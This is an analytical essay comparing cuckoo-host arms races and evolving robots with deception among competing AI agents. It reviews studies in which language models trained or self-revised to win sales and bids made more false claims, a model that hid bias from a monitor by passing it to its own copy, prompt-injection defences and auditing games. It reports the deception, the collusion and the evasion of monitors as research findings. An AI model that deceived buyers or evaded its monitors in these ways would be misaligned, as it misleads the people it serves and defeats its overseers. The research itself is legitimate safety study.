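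Once accepted, a cuckoo chick still has to get its hosts to bring enough food. Davies and colleagues found that reed warblers fed a single blackbird or song thrush chick less than a cuckoo chick of the same weight. The warblers fed the substitute chick as much as a cuckoo when a loudspeaker beside the nest played the begging calls of either a cuckoo or a whole brood of reed warblers. The cuckoo's rapid call seems to make up for the hosts seeing only one open mouth.

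Some hosts of other cuckoos do reject foreign chicks. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* notes that this rejection has led some parasites to evolve chicks that match the host's young in skin color or mouth markings.

### Acceptance, retaliation and rival parasites

Arms races do not always escalate. Of 58 cuckoo host species that researchers had tested by 1999, 15 rejected fewer than a quarter of poorly matched eggs. Among hosts of cowbirds, which are brood parasites of the Americas, the figure was 27 of 51. Some of these hosts may not have had time to adapt. Brown-headed cowbirds spread through North America over the last two centuries, and species that met them recently reject fewer eggs than long-standing hosts.

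For other hosts, acceptance may be the best response. A small bird may be unable to lift a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, and deserting the nest can leave it worse off than raising the intruder. Rejection can also limit its own spread. In a model by Takasu and colleagues, as rejection spreads, the number of cuckoos falls until the risk of parasitism is too low for rejection to benefit hosts, and the population settles at a mixture of hosts that reject and hosts that accept. Davies expects both kinds of case to occur in nature.

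Parasites might also force hosts to accept their eggs. Under the "mafia" hypothesis, a parasite returns to check on its egg and destroys the nest if the host has rejected it. Other parasites may destroy nests to make the host lay again at a time that suits the parasite, which biologists call farming. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models a population with both strategies.

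When farmers are common, hosts do best by rejecting the first foreign egg and accepting only after retaliation. This benefits mafia parasites, which return to the same host and get their second egg accepted. As mafia parasites spread, hosts do better to accept from the start and avoid losing a nest. Once most hosts do so, retaliation gains nothing, and farmers, which lay more eggs, take over again. If *r* is the number of eggs a mafia parasite lays for each egg a farmer lays, the two do equally well when the share of hosts that always accept is 1 − √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.75, for instance, that share is one half. The population swings around this point in widening cycles.

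These cycles require that rejecting an egg reduce the host's breeding success less than raising the foreign chick would. Otherwise the whole host population comes to accept every egg and keeps doing so. Field evidence for the hypothesis is disputed, because retaliation requires a parasite to monitor its victims and is hard to distinguish from farming. In one experiment cited by Abou Chakra and colleagues, warblers that accepted parasitic eggs did raise significantly more young than those that rejected them.

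A deceptive signal may also be a response to rivals. Greater honeyguides in Zambia lay in the dark burrows of little bee-eaters, and their chicks kill every other chick in the nest. Honeyguide eggs roughly match their hosts' eggs in size and shape, but bee-eaters rarely reject eggs that are too large. Spottiswoode (2013), in *A brood parasite selects for its own egg traits*, added foreign eggs, most of them much larger than the bee-eaters' own, to 46 nests, and the bee-eaters accepted them in 45.

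Visiting honeyguides did react to the foreign eggs. They puncture eggs with their bills when they lay, and they made an average of 23.5 holes in the foreign eggs, compared with 11.4 in the bee-eaters' own. Over a third of parasitized nests contained more than one honeyguide egg, and in those nests none of the 18 first-laid eggs that Spottiswoode could follow survived until close to hatching. A smaller egg is therefore probably harder for the next honeyguide to distinguish from the bee-eaters' eggs.

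Bee-eaters have other defenses against honeyguides. *A stab in the dark* reports that they deserted more than half of the nests that honeyguides had visited. *The sight of an adult brood parasite near the nest* (Tong, Horrocks and Spottiswoode, 2015) tested whether seeing a honeyguide made them reject a clutch. Many bee-eaters mobbed a dummy honeyguide, so they recognized the threat, but seeing it was not enough to make them reject foreign eggs.

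Rivalry probably matters much less for common cuckoos. A second cuckoo visited only 14% of the parasitized reed warbler nests at Davies' site, while the warblers rejected poorly matched eggs at 69% of nests.

### Which side adapts faster

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that arms races favor the side with more to lose, an idea biologists call the life–dinner principle. In Aesop's fable, the hare outruns the fox because the hare is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A hare that is caught leaves no more offspring, but a fox that fails can hunt again, so selection for speed should be stronger on hares.

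The strength of selection also depends on how often each side faces the contest. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* describes an imbalance in the opposite direction among insects whose larvae feed on a living host. Each of these insects must overcome a host's defenses, but many hosts never meet one. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* contrasts the life–dinner principle with this "rare-enemy" principle.

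Cuckoos benefit from the second asymmetry. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo egg loses its whole brood. But at a parasitism rate of 6%, a population that accepted every egg would lose only about 6% of its broods, while every living cuckoo hatched from an egg that a host accepted.

Similarly, a selling agent might constantly make claims about batteries, while the buying agents that read them spend most of their time on other tasks. The selling agent's developers would then have more reason to improve its claims than the buyers' developers have to improve detection, even if a bad purchase costs a customer far more than a lost sale costs the merchant. The buyers' developers would have more reason to improve detection if a single successful lie could empty a bank account, provided that the loss affected someone able to change the buying agent.

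### Signatures for AI agents

Egg signatures suggest that AI agents should use marks that are individual and hard to predict. For example, owners could mark their instructions to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or document so that an agent mistakes it for its owner's instructions. If all owners used the same mark, an attacker who learned it could deceive every agent, whereas a forgery of one agent's individual mark would usually fail on the rest.

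Software can detect forgeries far more reliably than cisticolas can. With six egg types, about one random forgery in six goes undetected, while a random six-digit code lets through one guess in a million, and the agent need not reject any genuine instruction. But an attacker that sees the code can copy it into its next message, whereas a cuckoo cannot change the look of its egg after seeing the nest. The code should therefore depend on a secret key and on the message itself, as a cryptographic signature does.

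A signature shows only who sent a message. The real seller of the headphones can sign a false claim of thirty hours of battery life. A drongo knows its own eggs because it laid them, but a buying agent has no similar template for a true battery claim. Unpredictability is more useful against false claims when it is in the receiver's checks. Buyers could each ask different questions or test different features, much as drongos seem to use whichever difference reveals a particular foreign egg.

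### AI personas as parasites

Some writers have applied parasitology to AI more directly. In 2025, users of chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported personas that emerged in long conversations and often talked mystically about spirals. The chatbots encouraged users to post texts that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. These writers treat the spreading pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as only a symptom. A persona could therefore express only goodwill while its pattern spread and harmed users. Like functional deception, this spread does not depend on intent, but it is deceptive only if the text also misleads people.

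The account predicts that competing strains should have begun to specialize by late 2026. For example, some might keep one user attached for months, while others spread quickly through public posts. Personas that still looked alike by then would be evidence against strong selection.

As of October 2026, no systematic count seems to exist that could test this prediction. Informal evidence suggests the phenomenon shrank before it could diversify. A moderator of one online forum estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, and the decline seems to have followed the retirement of GPT-4o. This fits the critics' view that the behavior came mainly from how developers had trained one model, and that no lineage of parasites was evolving. But it does not refute the prediction, because supporters had said that strains would take longer to diverge if few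 people were affected.

Critics also object that copies of a model's parameters are exact, so selection has no mutations to act on. That is true of the parameters, but users and chatbots rewrite the texts as they pass them on. A more serious objection is that an AI agent can work out which message will succeed without relying on selection. Supporters reply that human culture combines planning and selection. Many successful customs spread without anyone understanding why they work.

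### How AI arms races differ

An African cuckoo lays perhaps twenty eggs a year and cannot change how they look. A selling agent with access to a copy of the buying agent, by contrast, can test thousands of messages before it sends one. If each message has a 6.3% chance of passing, the rate the drongo study implies for cuckoo eggs, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts passes is 96%. The seller can then reuse the message that worked. A detector that stops nearly every first attempt may therefore provide little protection if senders can practice against it. Limiting the number of attempts makes the detector safer, as does basing part of each check on a secret or a random choice that a copy would not reveal.

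Receivers can also change much faster than birds. Some host birds have still not adapted to cowbirds that arrived generations ago, but a developer who notices a deception can correct every copy of a buying agent overnight. Senders can respond just as fast, and a correction may teach them what to avoid. Training a model against an imperfect lie detector can make the model more honest or better at evading the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

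Finally, many AI receivers may be copies of one model with the same blind spots, so a seller's message that fools one buying agent is likely to fool the others. The drongo simulation gives a rough idea of how much variety can matter. Cuckoos got about 6% of their eggs accepted by varied hosts, but would have got 64% accepted if each species had laid uniform eggs. The comparison is inexact because the drongos varied in the eggs they laid, and not necessarily in how they judged them. Buyers could gain some variety by using models from several developers, but they would gain less if those models learned from similar data and make similar mistakes.

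## Competition for an audience as selection for deception

In an arms race, receivers adapt as well as senders. Many warnings about AI agents concern a simpler situation, in which senders compete for an audience that stays as it is. The argument has four premises:

1. Receivers choose between senders by what the senders tell them.
2. False claims make a sender more appealing.
3. Receivers do not learn the truth in time to act on it.
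4. Training, self-revision or customer choice keeps whatever wins.

If all four hold, deception should spread even if no developer or merchant wants it to.

Suppose agents that sell headphones compete in pairs, and each loser's owner replaces it with a copy of the winner. Two agents that make the same claim are equally likely to win, but "thirty hours" beats "eighteen hours" with probability ½ + *a*. If a share *x* of the agents claim thirty hours, the share after one round is

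*x* + 2*ax*(1 − *x*).

When *a* = 0.06, the false claim wins 56% of the time, and its share grows from 1% to 50% in about forty rounds.

This result depends on how often buyers expose false claims. Suppose they expose a fraction *d* of the winning false claims before copying, and owners discard the exposed agents. While false claims are rare, they spread only if (1 + 2*a*)(1 − *d*) > 1. At *a* = 0.06, exposing about 11% of the winning false claims stops the spread.

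### Robots that went dark near food

The experiments closest to this model used simulated robots. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put groups of ten robots in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time near the food and lost points for time near the poison. They could also emit blue light without losing points, and the other robots could see it. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

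Each robot had 33 genes, which determined how its sensors controlled its movement and its light. In every generation, the experimenters bred from the 20% of robots with the most points and added random mutations. They ran 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

The first robots emitted blue light at random. As their descendants got better at finding food and staying there, more of the light came from around the food, so it became a useful cue and robots evolved to approach it. This harmed robots already feeding by bringing them competitors. From about the sixteenth generation, the light became less informative as robots emitted less of it, especially near the food. After 52 generations, they were much less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison. In a comparison experiment, robots that had to emit light at random continued to reveal the food, and other robots became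 more and more attracted to the light.

The robots never completely stopped revealing the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near it, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to how other robots responded to the light. Lighting up near food puts a robot at a disadvantage only if others respond. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so selection against lighting up near food weakened until new mutations offset the remaining selection. In 11 of the 20 populations, this selection was significantly stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, though the average correlation was weak.

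The experimenters also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through some runs. Robots then lit up near food a third less often, but the light remained just as informative because more robots gathered there.

The assumption that receivers choose based on what senders tell them therefore becomes less accurate as receivers adapt. If buying agents adapted like these robots, listings would probably convey little information, and there would be a mix of honest and dishonest sellers rather than an indefinite increase in deception.

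A robot that stays dark conceals information without signaling anything false. An earlier experiment with the same kind of robot found something closer to a false signal. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reports that unrelated robots bred for individual success tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of 20 populations, other robots still approached blue light. These groups scored lower than groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled, so being able to communicate left the robots worse off on average.

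Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction to blue light evolved early, when the light was still a good guide to food, and that robots later exploited it. The 2009 results point to another explanation. Because so many robots crowded around the food, even their infrequent light may have made the food a little easier to find. Approaching the light could still be worthwhile, and the light would be honest on average even though most robots were hiding the food.

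### Does falsehood win the audience?

The best-known evidence on whether false claims attract an audience comes from language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. For the sales task, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one.

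El and Zou used two training methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict each customer's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful. After training, each model wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news events, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material.

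El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The social media figures come from a single trained model, but the sales and election figures each combine results from two. In the sales pair, the 6.3% is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% is for Llama after text feedback. The election figures combine the vote gain for Llama with the disinformation and populism results for Qwen. The table lists each gain with the same model's rate of falsehood. Gains are in percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of choices against its untrained version.

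| Task | Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | False messages before | False messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
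| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Some of these changes are very small in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 to about 27 false pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. The margins of error that El and Zou report come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they measure the checker's consistency, not how much the result would vary if the model were retrained.

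Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. When El and Zou instead gave the simulated audience only demographic traits such as age and income, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 5.7%. Whether competition increases a particular kind of deception seems to depend a good deal on the audience.

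The sales results also show that falsehood was not the main reason the trained models won. After text feedback, 2.6% of Llama's pitches were false, so even if each one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, falsehood would explain only 2.6 points of the 5.9-point rise in win rate. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier wording. This limit applies only to the falsehoods GPT-4o flagged, and vague exaggerations may have helped more. For Qwen's social media posts, falsehood could explain up to 4.8 points of the 7.5-point gain.

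False claims may be a by-product of a style that wins customers. In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning a material. After rejection fine-tuning, it advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft silicone, a detail absent from the product description. If customers prefer specific pitches, training will favor specific details, and a model that lacks a detail may invent one.

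The argument still works if false claims accompany winning pitches without causing them to win, but the problem would then be easier to fix. A developer could discard false pitches before training and keep nearly all of the winning ones. If the false claims caused the wins, the developer would lose much more by discarding them. Comparing how often true and false pitches by the same model win would help show which is the case.

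### Bids that nobody can honestly win

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which deception was far more common. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two AI agents bid for a client's job. In one, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer needs 21 days and at least $3,500, while a senior developer needs 10 days and at least $6,500. Neither bidder can truthfully promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

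After a bidding session, the agent learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It analyzed the result and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models, with and without explicit permission to deceive. The results below are for agents whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Bids won before revision | Bids won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
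|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After revision, every model won more bids and made false claims in a larger share of its turns. Other results in the same study suggest that the false claims didn't cause the extra wins. When GPT-5 was permitted to deceive but not revised, its share of deceptive turns rose to 78%, but it won only 8% of bids. The revised agent was deceptive just as often and won 48%. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most, by 20 points, while its win rate rose the least.

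The revised agents may have told more effective lies, but they had also seen the client's feedback and the rival's bids, which would have helped an honest bidder too.

The figures from before revision are also hard to interpret. They come from a version in which each agent made a single proposal, and GPT-5 won 6% of sessions as one bidder and 4% as the other. Ying and colleagues don't explain why both rates are so low when the client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders. In the version with several turns, the two bidders' win rates add up to 100%, as they should.

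The measures of deception have a similar problem. If each session has one turn, the share of deceptive turns must equal the share of sessions with any deception, but for GPT-5 the shares are 64% and 94%. The improvement from 6% to 48% may therefore be partly due to how the experimenters measured the baseline. Even after revision, no model in the table won more than half of its bids.

Ying and colleagues also tried to produce honest competitors. They advised some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, agents given this advice often won, and Gemini won every bid, but about 40% of the advised agents' turns still contained false claims. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had revised their instructions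 without advice.

The measure counts distinct deceptive claims, so the higher count means these agents put more lies into fewer turns. Ying and colleagues instead interpret it as the extra rhetorical effort needed to win honestly. The experiment shows that agents told to be honest can win, but it provides little evidence about how agents that actually were honest would have done.

The evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations is similarly limited. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen each won all nine when advised to deceive. Qwen's win rate was 0.67, equivalent to six of the nine, when it was advised to be honest. The difference is sizable, but it comes from a few scenarios in which honest bidders would often have had to admit they could not meet the client's requirements.

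### An audience that never sees the product

Both experiments assume that receivers choose based on what they are told and never learn the truth. The client in *Evolving Deception*, played by GPT-4o, judged the bidders from the transcript alone. One of its criteria was whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A junior developer who needed 21 days would fail this test by admitting it and pass by falsely promising 14.

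Two human experts judged 50 sessions and agreed with GPT-4o's choice 96% of the time. They read the same bids and used the same criteria as GPT-4o, so their agreement suggests that the lies would have worked on people too, at least until the deadline passed.

GPT-4o also served as the auditor that counted deceptive claims. This is less of a concern because the auditor had access to each bidder's real abilities and its judgments generally matched those of human judges. A more serious limitation is that the agents all adapted to the same client. A client played by a different model might have responded to other qualities or been harder to deceive.

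El and Zou also tested their sales pitches on people. Participants compared descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated customers can stand in for real ones when choosing what to buy. However, no participant received a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might penalize fabrication, which could reduce the effect.

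How soon the truth comes out depends on the claim. A customer can tell whether a watch case is silicone when she opens the package, and a client knows by the fifteenth day that his online shop is late, but a voter may never discover that a candidate's statement was false. The delay also has to be short compared with the time between updates to the agent. If a merchant retrains its selling agent on each day's sales, but returns arrive three weeks later, the agent will have been updated about twenty times before the first complaint. Checks before the sale, penalties after it, or cross-examination by a rival could shorten the delay or reverse the incentive to deceive.

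Some merchants already have data on customers' experience after a sale, such as returns. Training an agent on sales minus returns would give that experience some weight, but false claims that customers don't notice or don't complain about would still count as successes.

### What the process keeps

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. To show this, they would have had to start with a mostly deceptive population, introduce a few honest agents and find that the honest ones did worse. They revised only one of the two bidders, and only once, so the experiment shows only how a revised agent does against an unrevised one. An honest agent that had learned from the same feedback might have done as well, and deceptive bidders might do much worse once most of their rivals made the same promises.

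The experiment may not have involved selection, because nothing kept the successful revisions and discarded the rest. Ying and colleagues' finding is still worrying, because a model that thinks about how to win may choose deception immediately, without needing many generations to find it by chance. According to the agents' own reflections, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

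El and Zou's training involved selection, since it kept the pitches customers preferred and discarded the rest. But it made only one pass through the data, so it cannot show whether falsehood would continue to increase, level off or decline with more training. The fine-tuning experiment in KnownLieBench, in which rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase lying, was also too small to settle this.

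Developers can also change what the process keeps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable restrictions on training models to sell products or attract engagement. A rule based on topic is fairly imprecise, because it blocks honest campaign messages and allows false claims about watch cases. Removing false messages from the training data would address the problem more directly, but developers would have to check whether the messages were true.

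The robot experiments suggest selecting groups instead of individuals. Floreano and colleagues bred some populations from all the robots in the best-performing 20% of groups, regardless of individual scores. Useful signals evolved even when the robots in a group were unrelated. Robots signaled mainly near the food in some populations and mainly near the poison in others, and groups that could communicate did better than groups that could not.

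An online marketplace could do something similar by promoting agents according to how satisfied buyers were with the marketplace as a whole. A seller that gained by misleading a buyer would then share in the loss. But a poor seller could benefit from the honesty of the others, so the marketplace would be less able to distinguish good agents from bad ones. Floreano and colleagues found a similar drawback. Without communication, the unrelated robots they selected by group had the lowest scores of any treatment.

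### When the receiver is a copy

Selection can also favor honesty when the sender and receiver are relatives. The usual explanation is Hamilton's rule, which Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) give in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. A behavior that costs an individual *c* and benefits another by *b* becomes more common when

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *r* is how closely related the two are. A gene for helping can spread because relatives are likely to carry copies of it.

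In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested whether this applies to honest signals. They put robots in groups of eight and varied relatedness from 0 to 1, defining it as the chance that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender. They measured reliability by how well the direction of the strongest blue light predicted the direction of the food.

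Signals were more reliable in groups of closer relatives (a correlation of 0.58), and those groups also found food more effectively. Relatedness had no significant effect on performance among robots that could not see blue light, so the benefit apparently came from communication. Unrelated robots did worse if they could see the light. Penalizing robots for emitting light had little effect on this pattern, which fits the earlier evidence that signals can be honest without a penalty for producing them.

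Other experiments support the general idea. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found that robots evolved to help each other when paired with their own clones, but not when paired with unrelated partners. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, signaling between bacteria partly broke down as relatedness fell.

AI agents are often exact copies of each other, so it might seem that they should be honest with one another. Suppose an honest answer about battery life costs the selling agent 10 in lost sales and saves the buying agent 15. Hamilton's rule then favors honesty if *r* is greater than two thirds. If both agents run the same model, their parameters are identical, which suggests that *r* is 1.

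But identical parameters favor honesty among AI agents only if the buyer's success affects which sellers, or which seller behavior, the process that changes the agents keeps. The robot experiments met the equivalent condition because the experimenters bred from successful receivers as well as successful senders, and both carried the same genes. Whether AI agents meet it depends on how that process works.

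If a developer trains one model as both merchant and buyer and adds the rewards together, honesty gains the buyer 15 and loses the merchant 10, so training should favor it. The agents then behave like full relatives. If a merchant trains its own copy on sales alone, the buyer's 15 has no effect on training, and the agents behave like strangers however similar their parameters are. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, both pitches in each training comparison came from the same model, but the reward did not include the customers' interests, and the model did not become more honest.

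Agents that change by rewriting their instructions or notes may start as relatives and become less related. Such agents pass on the text, so two copies of a model with separate notes can respond to different incentives from the first deal onward. Sharing the notes would restore some of the relatedness, but only if the agents or their owners judged each change by its effect on both sides.

Customer choice is harder to classify, because buyers and merchants both choose models. A model that was honest with its own copies would attract buyers but might lose merchants. The developer would have a reason to keep it honest only if buyers were worth more to the company than merchants.

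Selection also requires differences among the competitors. In the robot experiments, groups of clones with different genes competed with each other, so groups with useful signals could outcompete those without them. If one model ran every agent in a market, customers could not reward its honesty by choosing it over a less honest competitor.

Relatedness can also make it easier to deceive outsiders. The robots could not direct their signals at particular individuals, but AI agents may be able to recognize each other and treat copies differently from strangers. The loan-summary model that Smith and colleagues discuss passed its bias to a second copy of itself in language that was useful to the copy but misled everyone else, and the monitor did not catch it.

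### Rivals that stop talking

The argument so far is about what competition selects for. It does not imply that a model will lie more as soon as it has rivals, and one experiment found the opposite. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents run by GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement. The agents could send messages freely, and their instructions did not mention deception or strategy. The experimenters gave them fully aligned, competitive or mixed goals and collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

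Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitors and 19.31% for mixed groups. Competitors talked less and hoarded resources. When Shi and colleagues counted deception per opportunity to send a message instead of per message sent, the gap between aligned and competitive agents grew from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations. Fabrication was two to seven times as common in the late rounds, when the settlement was running short of resources, as in the early ones.

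This is evidence against the simple claim that competition makes language models lie. It is weaker evidence against the argument from selection, because the experiment compared agents with different goals and did not keep the most successful strategies. The experiment also involved only one model.

The high rate of deception among aligned agents may partly reflect mistakes, or promises that an agent later failed to keep. Functional deception has to benefit the sender, and agents with the same goals have less to gain by misleading each other. The agents' plans are consistent with this interpretation. Aligned agents deceived impulsively in about four rounds for every one in which they had planned to, while among competitors the ratio was reversed.

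In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents had planned to deceive, they withheld information and sent no deceptive messages. An experiment that requires agents to say something would miss this. For example, *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, separates an agent's private intention, public announcement and final action. This design is well suited to detecting broken promises, but it gives agents little opportunity to stay silent.

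Like the robots that went dark near food, the competing agents deprived receivers of information without telling them anything false. Silence deceives only if receivers draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a customer might assume that a seller who doesn't state a product's battery life has nothing to hide. If buyers expected every seller with a good battery life to state it, they could treat silence as a sign of a poor battery life, and sellers would gain little by hiding the figure.

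An auditor that compares each statement with the facts, as GPT-4o did in *Evolving Deception*, cannot detect concealment by omission. If competition led sellers to stop mentioning battery life, they would make fewer false claims, but buyers would learn less about the product.

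## Verification costs and how much lying they permit

Audits can catch false claims, but they cost money. Testing every battery wastes money when most merchants are honest, but if a buyer tests none, every merchant with a poor battery has a reason to lie. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and the amount of lying at its equilibrium depends on what a test costs the buyer and what it saves her.

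### The inspection game

Suppose a merchant who makes a false battery claim gains *g* if the buyer believes it and loses *L* if she catches it. An honest merchant gets zero. The buyer can check the claim before she pays, at a cost of *c*, and an undetected lie costs her *h*. Assume for now that checks are always accurate.

At equilibrium, buyers check some claims, and some claims are false. When buyers check with probability *p*, a liar expects (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. This equals the honest merchant's zero when

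*p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*).

When a share *x* of claims is false, a check saves the buyer *xh* on average. This equals the cost of the check when

*x* = *c* / *h*.

The merchants' payoffs thus determine how often buyers check, and the buyers' payoffs determine how often merchants lie. The table starts from *g* = 10, *L* = 40, *c* = 1 and *h* = 20 and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Share of claims that buyers check | Share of claims that are false |
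|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| A check costs 5 instead of 1 | 20% | 25% |
| A caught liar loses 80 instead of 40 | 11% | 5% |
| An undetected lie costs the buyer 40 instead of 20 | 20% | 2.5% |

Doubling the penalty reduces lying only temporarily. When merchants lie less, buyers have less reason to check, and lying returns to 5%. Slightly more lies then get through (4.4% of all claims instead of 4%), and buyers lose as much to the extra lies as they save on checks. An average claim costs a buyer *c* either way, since she is indifferent between paying for the check and taking the risk.

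### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some lies and reject some true claims. Let *d* be the chance that a check detects a lie, *f* the chance that it rejects a true claim, and *k* what a wrongful rejection costs the buyer. A check now saves her *xdh* and costs her *c* + (1 − *x*)*fk*. The two are equal when

*x* = (*c* + *fk*) / (*dh* + *fk*).

Suppose a check catches 80% of lies and rejects 5% of true claims, and each wrongful rejection costs the buyer 10. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 20 as before, 9% of claims are false. If the check were free, 3% would still be false, because buyers would skip some checks to avoid losing good deals.

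Buyers also have to check more often because checks miss some lies. A liar is now caught with probability *pd*, so the required checking rate rises to *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)), or 25% of claims in this example. The rate is slightly higher if false alarms also penalize honest merchants. If checks caught fewer than 20% of lies, lying would be profitable even if buyers checked every claim.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an inspection game to train language models. A solver writes code or declines to answer, and an auditor decides whether to flag the result. The paper's basic model gives the same formula with *d* and *f* both equal to 1, because auditing a bad answer always exposes it and auditing a good one always counts as a false alarm.

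They point out that learning agents generally do not settle at this equilibrium. When most answers are good, auditing only lowers the auditor's reward, so it learns to audit less. The solver then learns to take more shortcuts, which makes audits worthwhile again. To interrupt this cycle, Agarwal and colleagues let another program adjust both agents' rewards during training, aiming to keep answers good and audits rare. That combination is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards of the kind they consider.

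With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the method reduced hallucinated answers on programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternative tested. On LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, the reduction was 32% compared with training on a fixed reward. This is encouraging for developers who train both sides, but in a market nobody sets the payoffs of both merchants and buyers.

### Too few liars, or too many

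The formula assumes that enough merchants could gain by lying. Suppose only 3% of them have poor batteries. Even if all of those merchants lie, fewer than 5% of claims are false, so nobody checks and no liar is caught. If a check costs 5, lying is safe until a quarter of merchants have poor batteries. Reed warblers similarly accept odd eggs in places with few cuckoos.

At the other extreme, buyers can ignore claims altogether. If a buyer gains 10 by acting on a true claim and loses 20 by acting on a false one, compared with ignoring it, acting on an unchecked claim is worthwhile only while fewer than a third of claims are false. The share of false claims rises with the cost of a check and reaches a third when a check costs about 6.7. Above that cost, buyers do better to ignore the claim than to check it, and if more than a third of merchants would lie when unchecked, the claim becomes cheap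 talk and conveys no information.

### Committing to a checking rate

Lying persists at equilibrium because a buyer checks only when she expects to gain by it. A platform that can commit to checks in advance can deter lying. If it commits to checking 21% of listings, a liar's expected payoff is 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5. The checks cost the platform 0.21 per claim, while buyers who checked for themselves would lose an average of 1.

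Penalties also become useful again. If a caught liar loses 80, the platform needs to check only a little over 11% of listings. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this result for an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants report about themselves. If the agency announces its audit rates first, higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help it.

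One example from Das and colleagues has two types of applicant. The agency pays 1 to those who report the lower type and 2 to those who report the higher type, and fines a false claim to the higher type 4. If the agency audits with probability *p*, a low-type applicant expects 2 − 4*p* from lying and 1 from honesty, so honesty is the better choice when the audit rate is above one quarter. At exactly one quarter, the applicant is indifferent. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants do whatever harms the agency most, which here cuts its payoff from nearly 1.9 to 0.25. The agency should therefore audit at a rate slightly above one quarter. When audits are expensive, its best policy may be to let some low-type applicants lie.

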